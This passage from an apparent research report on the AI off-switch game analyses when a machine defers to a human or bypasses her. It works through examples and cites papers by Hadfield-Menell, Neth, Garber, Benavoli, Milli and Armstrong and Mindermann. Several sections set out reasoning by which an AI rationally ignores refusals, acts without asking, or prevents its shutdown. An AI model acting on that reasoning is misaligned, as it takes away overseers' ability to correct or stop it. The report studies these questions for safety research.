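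The other remark concerns replacing an uncertain reward function with its average, which changes nothing as long as the machine can't learn more about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an off switch breaks this condition, because a human who presses it gives the machine evidence about the reward. That is right when her decision depends on which reward function is hers. When it doesn't, pressing the switch doesn't help the machine distinguish between the remaining candidates, so the condition holds again and the machine may as well use the average. In the café example, it orders fish, with an expected reward of 2.8.

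A designer could change the outcome by penalizing the machine for bypassing the human, an extension that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention but leave for later work. When the rewards agree and the human is reliable, any positive penalty is enough to make the machine defer. When her answer is uninformative and the action looks good on average, the penalty has to exceed (1 − p)E[U]. This threshold is 1.4 in the example, and would be 1.4 million if every value were a million times larger. The machine would then defer because of the penalty, and its uncertainty would contribute nothing.

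### Why more uncertainty seemed to mean more deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise their analysis differently, concluding that the more uncertain an agent is, the stronger its incentive to preserve its off switch. This is true in their graphs because they give the agent a normal distribution (a bell curve) over U, which always has some probability on both sides of zero. Widening the curve moves more probability to the side of zero opposite the mean and makes the values there more extreme, so a human who catches the bad cases becomes more useful.

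Their Theorem 2 shows what the variance is doing. If U is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(correction)

Here the slope π′(U) is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, U. A correction is any decision of hers that overrules what the machine would have done by itself. The variance is always multiplied by the slope. If her decision is unrelated to U, the slope is zero everywhere and only the negative term remains. For example, if μ = 2.8 and she stops the action half the time regardless of U, Δ is again −1.4 for any σ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret the negative term as the loss the machine would expect if a random event such as lightning triggered the off switch.

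The bell curve isn't essential. For any distribution,

Δ = Cov(π(θ), U) − |E[U]| · Pr(correction)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the human tends to allow the action more often when it is worth more. For the rational customer whom the machine asks about fish, the covariance is 4.32 and the chance of a correction is 0.4, so Δ = 4.32 − 2.8 × 0.4 = 3.2. For a customer whose answer doesn't depend on her reward function, the covariance is zero.

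Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined the effect of deliberately keeping a robot uncertain, for instance by having it treat its evidence about a customer as noisier than it is. The robot served customers drawn from a known population. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and exaggerating the uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain will defer readily but be too inefficient to be worth having. With an unidentified reward, the extra variance would be multiplied by a slope of zero, so the robot would become less useful without becoming more deferential.

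### Information about the reward

*Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (michaelcohen, 2023), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes a similar point without the off-switch game. A machine that doesn't expect any future observation to change its beliefs will simply act on the average of the utility functions it considers plausible, no matter how many there are. Being unsure of its utility function is therefore not enough to make it cautious, though people tend to think it is. The post suggests that designers who want caution should look at expected information gain, which measures how far the machine expects its later beliefs to move from its present ones. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that uncertainty matters only while there is information left to gain.

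In the café, a rational customer's first answer about fish has an expected information gain of 0.97 bits, and repeating the question adds nothing. More generally, according to michaelcohen, a Bayesian agent's expected information gains over all future steps have a finite sum with probability 1, so the expected gain per step must approach zero.

Information gain is a better guide than uncertainty, but a machine can gain information from a human without having an incentive to defer to her. Suppose the customer has mixed up the two buttons, so that she stops the fish order if she likes fish and allows it if she doesn't. The machine knows about the mix-up, so it learns from her answer whether she likes fish. But deferring means carrying out her decision, which yields 0.4 × (−8) = −3.2, so Δ is −6. The machine would do better to listen and then do the opposite. Or suppose fish is worth +10 or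 +4, and she allows the order in both cases but smiles only if it is worth +10. The machine again learns her reward function, but Δ is zero because nothing she might reveal would change the order. The incentive to defer requires information about the sign of U and a human whose decisions follow that sign.

A machine can also have a reason to defer when it is certain about the reward. In a footnote, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly could still need an off switch, because she might know some fact about the world that it doesn't. Suppose the machine is certain that the customer likes fresh fish and hates spoiled fish, but only she has seen this morning's delivery. If it assigns probability 0.6 to the fish being fresh, worth +10, and 0.4 to it being spoiled, worth −8, then Δ is 3.2. This incentive can persist however much the machine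 learns about what she wants, but it depends on her continuing to know useful things that the machine doesn't. That assumption is shaky for a machine with far better access to information than any person.

### Rewards that no possible choice could separate

So far we have assumed that the human's answers are uninformative. That could happen even with a human who makes no mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* makes the informational assumption behind Theorem 1 explicit by adding a player called Nature, who moves first and fixes what the action is worth. The human sees that move and the robot does not. Even if this human is also rational, and the robot can ask her about any decision as often as it likes, more than one reward function may fit all her answers equally well.

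Those reward functions must agree on whether each action the machine can propose is worth at least 0. If an action were worth at least 0 under one of them and less than 0 under another, a rational, informed human would allow it in the first case and stop it in the second. The machine could then separate the two reward functions by proposing that action, which contradicts the assumption that no choice separates them. Δ is therefore zero throughout, and a machine that acts without asking does what the human would have allowed.

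After so much questioning, the remaining ambiguity is the kind Amin and Singh call representational, a change in the units or the zero point of the reward. Changing the units multiplies the reward by a positive number, which can't turn a good action into a bad one. The zero point caused trouble earlier only because the machine had never watched the customer choose between a dish and nothing. Offering her curry or nothing settles that. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) builds this comparison into the model by replacing the fixed value of 0 for switching off with the human's utility for the status quo. The model then compares the action with leaving things as they are, and adding a constant to both utilities doesn't change which is better for her.

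The signalling model also shows how much depends on the human being rational. In it, the human sends a signal, and then the robot chooses its move. The human decides whether to press the switch only if the robot defers. Each type of human has a set of tastes and a degree of rationality, but the robot observes only the behaviour that results from both. People with opposite tastes can behave identically if their errors differ in the right way. The robot would then be left with possible rewards that favour different actions, and the human's answers wouldn't help it distinguish between them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, find that observing a person of unknown rationality in more environments doesn't resolve this kind of ambiguity.

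### Certainty about what to do

If the remaining reward functions agree on every decision, it may not matter that the machine never learns which is true. Shah raised this in the comments under *IRL in general environments*, another forum post by michaelcohen. Shah accepted michaelcohen's point that a Bayesian agent won't become certain of an unidentifiable utility function, even in the limit, but asked why the agent needed that certainty if it was certain about the policy. In reply, michaelcohen said that perhaps they didn't disagree.

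They returned to the subject under the post on information gain, where michaelcohen argued that an agent needs a good grasp of the true utility function by the time it stops learning much. He suggested that this might amount to the optimal policy being identifiable. Shah thought even identifying the optimal policy was more than necessary, because a household robot that never finds the best cleaning schedule is fine as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

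Shah is right about the quality of the machine's decisions. Fish is the correct order whether it is worth +10 or +4, and a machine that averages the two values will order it. But Δ is zero when the machine is certain about the policy, so that certainty can't guarantee that the machine will defer. Shah accepted this too. If a machine's prior were sure to include the truth and it interpreted its evidence correctly, Shah wrote, maximising expected utility would seem fine even though the machine would prevent people from shutting it down. Such a machine would be "aligned but not corrigible". Shah objected to relying on uncertainty because both conditions seem hard to meet. A result that assumes both conditions hold doesn't help someone who wants an off switch in case one of them fails.

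The machine's certainty about a policy also depends on the environment in which it became certain. When the café changed its menu, that alone was enough to make the machine uncertain.

### Decisions the human never faces

The argument about rational, informed humans applies only to decisions the machine can put to them, and many decisions are too fast or too numerous for that. If the kitchen closes in a minute and the customer isn't answering her phone, the machine can't defer to her. It orders fish for an expected value of 2.8, with a 0.4 probability that she gets a lunch worth −8. Her answer would have raised the expected value by 3.2, but the machine can't get that answer, however rational she is. Emergencies are especially difficult because the machine has rarely seen how people behave in them and may have no time to ask.

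New decisions can also give the machine reason to defer. When the remaining reward functions disagree about a choice and a rational, informed human is available, the machine has a positive incentive to consult her. Her answer removes the incentive for that choice, but not for the next unfamiliar one. A machine whose circumstances keep changing could therefore go on deferring for a long time, provided that the remaining reward functions keep disagreeing about the new choices and the human can still judge them.

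### Outcomes the human cannot judge

The customer may not be able to resolve the machine's uncertainty. Suppose the chef invents a dish she has never tasted, and the machine estimates that it is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. A rational customer decides on her own estimate, which is the same whether or not she would enjoy the dish. If she shares the machine's odds, she always lets the order go ahead, and Δ is zero. If she puts her chance of liking it at only 0.4, she expects −0.8 and always stops the order. Deferring then has a value of zero, Δ is −2.8, and the machine does better by its own estimate to order without her. However, if her pessimism reflects something the machine doesn't know, her refusal is informative.

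Garber and colleagues objected that earlier models gave the human all the machine's information. Their 2024 paper, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, analyses gaps between what the two know by giving each player its own observations. If the machine's observations are only a garbled version of the human's, she knows everything it knows, and it loses nothing by always deferring. Giving either player better information never lowers the players' expected payoff, but making the human better informed can lead the machine to defer less.

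For example, suppose that each day the kitchen has either soup, worth 3 to the customer, or fish, worth +10 if fresh and −8 if spoiled. Soup and fish are equally likely, and so are fresh and spoiled fish. Only the machine can see which dish the kitchen has, and it proposes only "lunch". A customer who knows nothing about the fish does best to allow every order. The machine then loses nothing by deferring, and the average payoff is 2.

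The customer now learns each morning whether the fish delivery was fresh, but she still cannot see the dish. The best plan is for her to stop lunch whenever the fish was spoiled. On fish days the machine defers, and her decision raises the average payoff from 1 to 5. On soup days she would reject a good lunch half the time, so the machine bypasses her, because deferring would yield 1.5 and ordering at once yields 3. The average payoff over all days rises to 4, and the machine defers only half as often as it could before. If she could also see the dish, she would allow soup every time and stop only spoiled fish. The average would still be 4, and the machine could defer to her every day without lowering the payoff.

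## How much a human's decision to switch off reveals

A rational, informed human stops every harmful action and allows every good one. Most people usually do this, but sometimes they misread a proposal, press the wrong button or lose patience. How far a machine should trust such a person depends on how often she errs and on which decisions. Suppose the machine has an exact model of her errors, although in practice it may have to infer them together with her reward function.

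### A known error rate

Take the order of fish again, worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. The customer knows which it is, but makes the wrong decision with probability ε in either case. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 8 × ε = 6 − 9.2ε

Ordering at once is still worth 2.8, so the machine defers only when ε is below 3.2/9.2, or about 0.35. Δ is 2.28 at an error rate of 10% and −0.48 at 40%, so at 40% the machine orders without asking.

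The same calculation works for any belief about the action's value U. Let G be the expected gain from the action, counting every loss as zero, and L the expected loss, counting every gain as zero. In the example, G is 6 and L is 3.2. Acting at once is worth G − L, and deferring is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. If G is larger than L, Δ is positive only when ε is below L/(G + L). If L is larger, the machine's best alternative to deferring is to switch itself off, and the limit is G/(G + L). In either case, the limit is at most one half and can be far smaller.

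*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which even a small rate of human error makes deferring the worse choice. It changes the hotel story from *Human Compatible* so that the robot believes the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Deferring to an owner who never errs is worth 40.5, only 0.5 more, and each percentage point of error lowers the value of deferring by 0.41. The robot therefore does better to book without asking if the owner's error rate is above about 1.2%.

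| Belief about the action | G | L | Highest error rate at which the machine defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, +10 or −8, odds 0.6 to 0.4 | 6 | 3.2 | 35% |
| Hotel in *Human Compatible*, −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Hotel in Neth, −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Fish, +10 or −8, odds 0.987 to 0.013 | 9.87 | 0.11 | 1.1% |

The first and last rows can describe the same customer after the same unlimited record of surprise lunches. In the last row, the designer started with a probability of 0.74 that she likes fish and 0.01 that she likes curry, and her orders never changed the ratio between them. The machine in the first row waits for her answer if her error rate is below 35%, while the machine in the last row waits only if it is below about 1%. The machines differ only in their priors, which no observation of her orders could correct. Her answer to a proposal could correct them, but if she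 errs 2% of the time, the machine in the last row has no reason to wait for it.

The off-switch game was attractive because designers find it hard to write down the right reward function, and a machine that always defers would spare them from having to do so. Neth's general objection is that once people can err, whether the machine defers depends on its prior over their preferences, which is presumably just as hard to get right.

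With a single machine and a fixed human error rate, a higher rate always gives the machine less reason to defer to the human. But in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) found cases with two machines where a robot prefers supervision more as the human becomes less rational.

### Needless stops and missed dangers

A supervisor can err by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* gives each mistake its own rate. If she stops good actions at rate s and allows bad ones at rate m, deferring to her is worth (1 − s)G − mL.

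In the fish example, deferring is worth 6(1 − s) − 3.2m, where s is the share of good orders the customer stops and m is the share of bad orders she lets through. If she never stops a good order, the machine defers to her however many bad ones she lets through, because deferring is always worth at least the 2.8 it gets from ordering at once. If she catches every bad order but also stops more than 53% of the good ones, the machine no longer defers. In Neth's hotel case, the robot stops deferring to an owner who catches every bad booking if she turns down more than about 1.2% of the good ones. When acting at once has positive expected value, only needless stops give a machine a reason to bypass the human, so it is more likely to disable a cautious supervisor's switch than a lax one's.

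Wängberg and colleagues (2017) derive their formula by modelling the human as a player who never errs but whose goals vary. Nature first fixes the action's value, then determines whether the human maximises or minimises her utility. This lets them apply standard game theory to any belief about U, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed a normal distribution over U when they modelled an erring human.

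*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) calls this setting artificial because people who make mistakes are not trying to make themselves worse off, and because the robot in the model never learns anything from their preferences. The first complaint does not affect the arithmetic, since with only two options a mistake and a deliberately bad choice are the same choice. The second is more serious, because the purpose of an assistance game is for the robot to learn from human behaviour.

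The formula also overstates the loss from human mistakes when those mistakes are mostly small, because it assumes that the human is as likely to stop a very good action as a slightly good one. Suppose good actions are equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and she stops all those worth 1 and none worth 19. She stops half of the good actions, so the formula puts her average loss at half of the average gain of 10, which is 5. Her actual average loss is 0.5.

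### Errors that depend on the stakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human whose mistakes are mostly small. She is Boltzmann-rational, and the chance that she allows an action worth U is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

where a higher β again means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, she wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 27% of the time, but one worth 5 less than 1% of the time. The expected cost of her mistakes is never more than about 0.28/β, however much is at stake. In the fish example with β = 1, Δ is 3.199, almost the same as with a rational customer.

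Theorem 2, the formula for Δ when the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution, applies to her and to any other human whose chance of allowing the action varies smoothly with U. With μ and σ² again the mean and variance, the derivation starts from Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(μ, 0) and splits U into its mean and its deviation from the mean:

E[π(U)U] = μE[π(U)] + E[(U − μ)π(U)]

The last term measures how far the human's decisions follow the action's value. The normal density p has the special property that (u − μ)p(u) = −σ²p′(u), so integration by parts moves the derivative from p to π:

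E[(U − μ)π(U)] = −σ² ∫ π(u)p′(u) du = σ² ∫ π′(u)p(u) du = σ²E[π′(U)]

What remains is μE[π] − max(μ, 0). If μ is positive, this equals −μ(1 − E[π]), which is minus the mean times the chance that she stops the action. If μ is negative, it equals −|μ|E[π], which is minus the size of the mean times the chance that she allows it. In both cases, the probability is that of a correction C, a decision that overrules the machine's own best guess. Therefore

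Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

For a Boltzmann-rational human, the slope π′ is βπ(1 − π). The factor π(1 − π) is largest when she is equally likely to allow or stop the action, and close to zero when she is almost certain to do one or the other. A supervisor who stops nearly everything therefore contributes little to the first term, even if she would allow an excellent action.

The formula is easiest to evaluate when the human estimates the action's value with a normally distributed error of standard deviation s and allows the action if the estimate is positive. Suppose μ is 3.

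| Machine's uncertainty σ | Human's error s | Chance of a correction | σ²E[π′] | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 27% | 1.07 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 4 | 27% | 0.60 | −0.22 |

Both machines expect the human to overrule them at the same rate. In the first row, differences in true value account for 64% of the variance in her impression, so a refusal is good evidence that the action is bad. In the second row they account for 36%, and most of her refusals reflect her own errors. With these numbers, the machine defers only if that share is at least 49%. If μ were 10 and the total spread of her impressions stayed the same, the threshold would be 84%.

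Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They argue that the car should not offer its passenger a way to turn it off, because it is nearly certain that driving on is right and the toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's problem is limited reasoning. Suppose driving on is worth 10 with a σ of 1, and the toddler's impression has an error of 20. Then σ²E[π′] is 0.02 and |μ| · Pr(C) is 3.09, so Δ is about −3.1.

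The car's decision to ignore the toddler depends on μ, σ and π, which are all its own estimates. Most people would agree with that decision, but a car would also ignore an adult if it wrongly estimated that her judgement was no better than a toddler's, or if it was wrongly certain of its route and expected even a few needless stops.

### Listening without being bound

In Neth's hotel case, if the owner answers wrongly 2% of the time, deferring is worth 39.68, which is less than the 40 from booking at once. A robot that could hear her answer and then choose freely would still get 40, because it would book regardless of her answer. If she refuses, Bayes' rule gives an 84% chance that she doesn't want the hotel. But an unwanted hotel is worth −5 to her on average and a wanted one is worth 45, so booking after her refusal still has an expected value of about 2.76.

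The robot can lose by having to obey the human's answer, but not by hearing it. Although this distinction made no difference in the original game, Neth points out that it matters once the human's answers can be wrong. The robot can then value her answer, or at least not object to hearing it, and still be unwilling to be bound by it. So a designer can't conclude that a robot that asks for permission will accept a refusal.

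Engineers might be able to fix some sources of error, such as a noisy microphone that turns "no" into "yes". Others are harder to fix, because people lie about what they want, sometimes for strategic reasons and sometimes even to themselves. Designers could try to make the machine ignore the possibility that people lie, but Neth replies that a machine that naive about people would do badly at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

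Neth accepts that a machine with a reasonable prior is right not to defer to someone who is probably mistaken. If the prior is strange, the same reasoning can lead to terrible decisions, some of them irreversible. Neth borrows an example from Russell, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that is confident in the plan and slightly doubts people's answers could carry it out without asking. Even one such case may be too many, and Neth sees no good reason to expect them to be extremely rare.

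### Obedience and value

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) see more to gain from disobedience. Their example is a self-driving car, which should give up control if its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not if a child switches to manual driving by accident. In their model, a human orders an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. They measure the robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is the extra reward it expects compared with following every order. A robot that always obeys therefore has an advantage of zero.

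In the simplified version of the game, the robot's actions don't affect which situations come next. The best robot updates on each order and chooses the action with the highest average reward under its posterior. Its autonomy advantage is never negative. Always obeying is optimal if and only if the human is rational. If she is, her latest order is the best action under every reward function that still fits her orders, so it is also the best action on average. The robot therefore obeys even if it never finds out which of these functions is hers.

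If the human makes mistakes, the best robot sometimes disobeys. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's estimate of the reward converges to the truth, its advantage over an obedient robot approaches the maximum and it ends up obeying only optimal orders. In their simulations, with ten possible actions and ten features that determine their reward, obedience fell steadily as the robot learned. Less rational humans eventually gained more from a disobedient robot, but it learned more slowly from their noisier orders. When human behaviour cannot identify the reward, the estimate is not guaranteed to converge to the truth, so the result does not cover situations where the rewards consistent with that behaviour favour different actions.

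All this assumes that the robot's model of the human is correct. Milli and colleagues also tested robots with the wrong list of features. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and could earn less reward than one that always obeyed. In the café, if a customer orders whatever arrives fastest but the machine's model includes only taste, her sensible orders look like mistakes to the machine. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary at first, but still reached the maximum advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. In their simulations, however, every feature varied at random from step to step, so the robot could eventually learn from orders how much each one mattered. If a feature never varies while the robot is watching, the robot's estimate of its importance stays at the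 prior.

They also propose a test for missing features, using a simpler robot that ignores its prior and adopts whichever reward function makes the orders most probable. With a suitable limit on the size of the rewards, this robot follows a first order whenever some reward function in its model would make that order the best choice. If it often calculates that it should reject first orders, its model is probably missing something. In the simulations, the robot obeyed ten orders unconditionally, checked how often it would have followed each one if it had been the first, and went on obeying if the rate was too low. It earned more than a robot without the test when features were missing, and as much when none were. The simpler robot also acts the same way if it has the wrong value for how noisy a Boltzmann-rational human is, while the optimal robot may not.

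### Learning from earlier choices

In the off-switch game, the machine's belief about U is given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* also models how the machine forms that belief. The human signals by choosing between pairs of options. From her choices, the machine computes a posterior over her whole utility function, then proposes a new option to replace the status quo. If it defers, she compares the two with the same kind of noisy judgement as in the table above. The formula for the value of deferring amounts to Theorem 2 applied to the difference in value between the new option and the status quo.

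Benavoli and colleagues confirm two results of the original game in this setting: deferring is always optimal if the human is rational, and never optimal if she errs and the machine is certain of her utility. If she errs and the machine is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on the numbers, and for the machine with a σ of 3 it wasn't. To be certain of her utility, the machine must be certain of everything that affects what the options are worth, including facts about the world. A machine that knew the customer's tastes but not whether the fish was fresh would still count as uncertain.

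Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, in each of which a machine learned from 30 noisy choices. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Three machines that represented their uncertainty in different ways often did, and the choice of method made little difference. They conclude that designers should avoid models that make predictions without measuring uncertainty, as standard neural networks do. The simulations somewhat favour the uncertain machines, because the human's utility functions came from the same type of distribution that the machines used as a prior. The signalling-game paper leaves open how the results depend on the prior, and says that human and machine are unlikely to share one in practice.

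The machine in this model can never fully identify the human's utility function. If she chooses without noise, it learns only how she ranks the options. This is harmless if she is also rational when she decides about the switch, because the machine can then rely on her to stop an action exactly when it is worse than the status quo. If she errs, the sizes of the gains and losses matter too. For example, if fish is worth −0.1 under θ₂ instead of −8, the highest error rate at which the machine defers falls from 35% to 0.7%.

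Whether the machine can learn the sizes of possible gains and losses depends on how the human errs. A Boltzmann-rational customer errs less often when more is at stake, so the frequency of her errors reveals these sizes. If a customer instead errs at the same rate on every decision, even unlimited choices reveal only her ranking of the options and her error rate. The machine must then take the size of a possible loss from its prior, so its decision whether to defer also depends on that prior.

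### Choices between options she cannot compare

A person can also look unreliable because the machine asked her the wrong kind of question. Suppose a machine offers a customer a tastier dessert and a healthier one, and neither seems better to her overall. If the machine requires an answer, she picks the tastier dessert six times out of ten. A machine that assumes she has a single utility function and a fixed error rate will infer that she errs 40% of the time. That rate is above the 35% limit for the fish order, so the machine will order fish without asking her, although she may never be wrong about fish.

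Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this. A human forced to choose between incomparable options looks irrational to the machine because she may choose differently when the same options come up again. They note that developers of language models usually collect preferences this way, showing people two answers and making them pick one. They propose letting people say that they can't choose, and having the machine learn several utility functions at once, such as one for taste and one for health. One option is then worse than another only if it scores lower on every function.

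They distinguish this from a limit of discernibility, where a person has only one utility function but two options are too close for her to tell apart. If she has to choose anyway, she will sometimes pick the slightly worse one, which is an error, though usually a minor one. The reversals over dessert are not errors, because neither choice was wrong.

The theory's guarantee is weaker when options can be incomparable. With several utility functions and a rational human, the signalling-game paper proves only that no other move is better than deferring on every utility function. Acting at once may also meet that condition, in which case the theory doesn't determine which to choose. According to the paper, machines can be expected to defer more often in such cases because several utility functions are harder to estimate than one, but it does not prove this.

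### A rational human who sees something else

A human who never makes a mistake can still give answers that are unhelpful to the machine, if each of them knows something that the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* illustrates this with a user who wants to delete some files. Her operating system is either version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

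| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 expects a payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Both decisions are rational given what each user knows, but both are wrong when the code is legacy, because it works on version 1.0, where the user blocks it, and fails on version 2.0, where the user allows it.

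The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code, which raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. A user who knows this plan can infer from being asked that the code is modern, which is why Garber and colleagues describe deferring as a form of implicit communication. The assistant bypasses the user half the time even though she is rational and both players want the same thing.

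As in the example of soup and fish, giving the user better information can make the assistant ask less often. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant of the file game that has three system versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the user sees her full version number instead of just the first digit, the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant asks her half as often.

Letting the assistant and the user communicate doesn't reliably restore deference either. If the assistant can report everything it sees, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers. If the user can report everything she sees, there is an optimal plan in which it never does. For cases where communication is more limited, Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. They leave open how often such games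 arise outside their examples. Their model also has only one round and lets the assistant ask without penalty.

The best plan in the file game depends on the user knowing how the assistant decides when to ask. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who ignores this and judges each request only by what she sees herself. With such a user, more information can lower the payoff, so an assistant that could choose what to show her might do better by showing her less.

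## When the human's errors are as unknown as the reward

The machine proposes fish and the customer presses the off switch. If she is rational, she dislikes fish, but if she tends to refuse things she would enjoy, she may like it very much. A machine with an exact model of her errors could weigh these explanations. No real machine has such a model, so it has to infer her planner and her reward function together from the same behaviour.

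### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann treat the planner as a function p that maps a reward function R to a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the policy she actually follows. To separate the problem from a lack of data, they assume that the machine already knows π in full. It can predict what she will do in every state, so watching her for longer would add no information.

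Even then, according to their Theorem 1, π rules out no reward function. For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. For example, if a customer would order the surprise lunch every day whatever her tastes, her orders are consistent with any tastes. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of result a "no free lunch" theorem because it shows that data can't support conclusions without assumptions. Whatever the machine then does for the customer, it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

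The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. To update on behaviour, the machine needs the probability of that behaviour under each reward function, which is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. This has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the situation to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be. Even Amin and Singh's experimenter, who could design any environment, would only learn more of π here, and π was never the missing part.

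### Simplicity does not single out the true pair

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference, Occam's razor, would help the machine. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs more probability, typically halving the probability with each extra bit.

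Three compatible pairs are very simple and quite useless:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean in the café |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She cares about nothing and orders by habit |
| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | She wants only to do whatever she does |
| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | She hates whatever she does and always picks what she hates most |

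Each of the three degenerate pairs in the table is at most a few lines of code longer than the simplest compatible pair. Running the simplest pair's planner on its reward function produces π, and a few more lines turn π into any of the three. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't remove the problem. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because in each degenerate pair one of the two is trivial.

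They also conjecture that the pair people would accept as a fair account of someone is much longer. It would have to describe her biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number she has just seen changes what she will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour.

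This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument, because a long description can still be the shortest one available. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that generates it may derive it from people's real wants and habits. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, because they have to construct π before they can use it.

The problem of reversed pairs doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Applying −p to −R then gives p(−(−R)), which is p(R). So if a pair is compatible with a person's behaviour, the pair with both planner and reward reversed is too, and its program is the original with two minus signs added. For example, someone who pursues what she wants behaves the same in every environment as someone who wants the exact opposite and always acts against her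 own wants. Because the two pairs are almost equally simple, Occam's razor can barely favour one over the other, even if the true pair is the simplest of all.

All this assumes a "reasonable" programming language. Program length depends on the language, and anyone could invent one in which the program for the true pair is the single symbol 0 and the program for every rival is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if it can turn any pair into its reverse, or into any of the degenerate pairs, by adding at most c to the program's length. This requires short code for a few operations, such as running a planner on a reward function or putting a minus sign in front of both, and ordinary languages have such code. But it is a matter of intuition how small c must be, and defining which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

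### What a press of the switch means

This report applies Armstrong and Mindermann's framework to off switches, which they don't discuss. Take the action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Let q be the machine's probability that the human is rational. If she isn't rational, she is perverse, which means she always does the opposite of what a rational person with her reward function would do. Suppose for now that the machine gives +10 and −8 the same probabilities whether she is rational or perverse.

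If the machine defers, a rational human lets the action through when it is worth +10, and a perverse one lets it through when it is worth −8. Deferring is therefore worth

q × 0.6 × 10 − (1 − q) × 0.4 × 8 = 9.2q − 3.2

Acting at once is worth 2.8, so Δ is 9.2q − 6, which is positive only if q exceeds 6/9.2, or about 0.65. The same threshold applies if the machine asks first but can ignore the answer. After a press, either she is rational and the action is worth −8, with weight 0.4q, or she is perverse and it is worth +10, with weight 0.6(1 − q). The machine obeys only if its estimate after the press is negative, which requires 3.2q to exceed 6(1 − q) and so gives the same threshold for q.

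| q before the press | q after the press | Estimated value of the action after the press | The machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.86 | −5.4 | Obeys |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | −0.96 | Obeys |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | +1 | Acts anyway |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | +2.8 | Acts anyway |

The first press lowers q because the machine already thought the action was probably good, so a refusal looks a little perverse. Further presses change nothing, because both remaining explanations predict them with certainty.

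For a single press, the limit on 1 − q is the same 35% as the limit on a known error rate, but the two cases differ when the machine asks again. If the human errs independently 40% of the time, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98% of the time. If instead the machine assigns a 40% probability to her being perverse, her answers after the first give it no further information.

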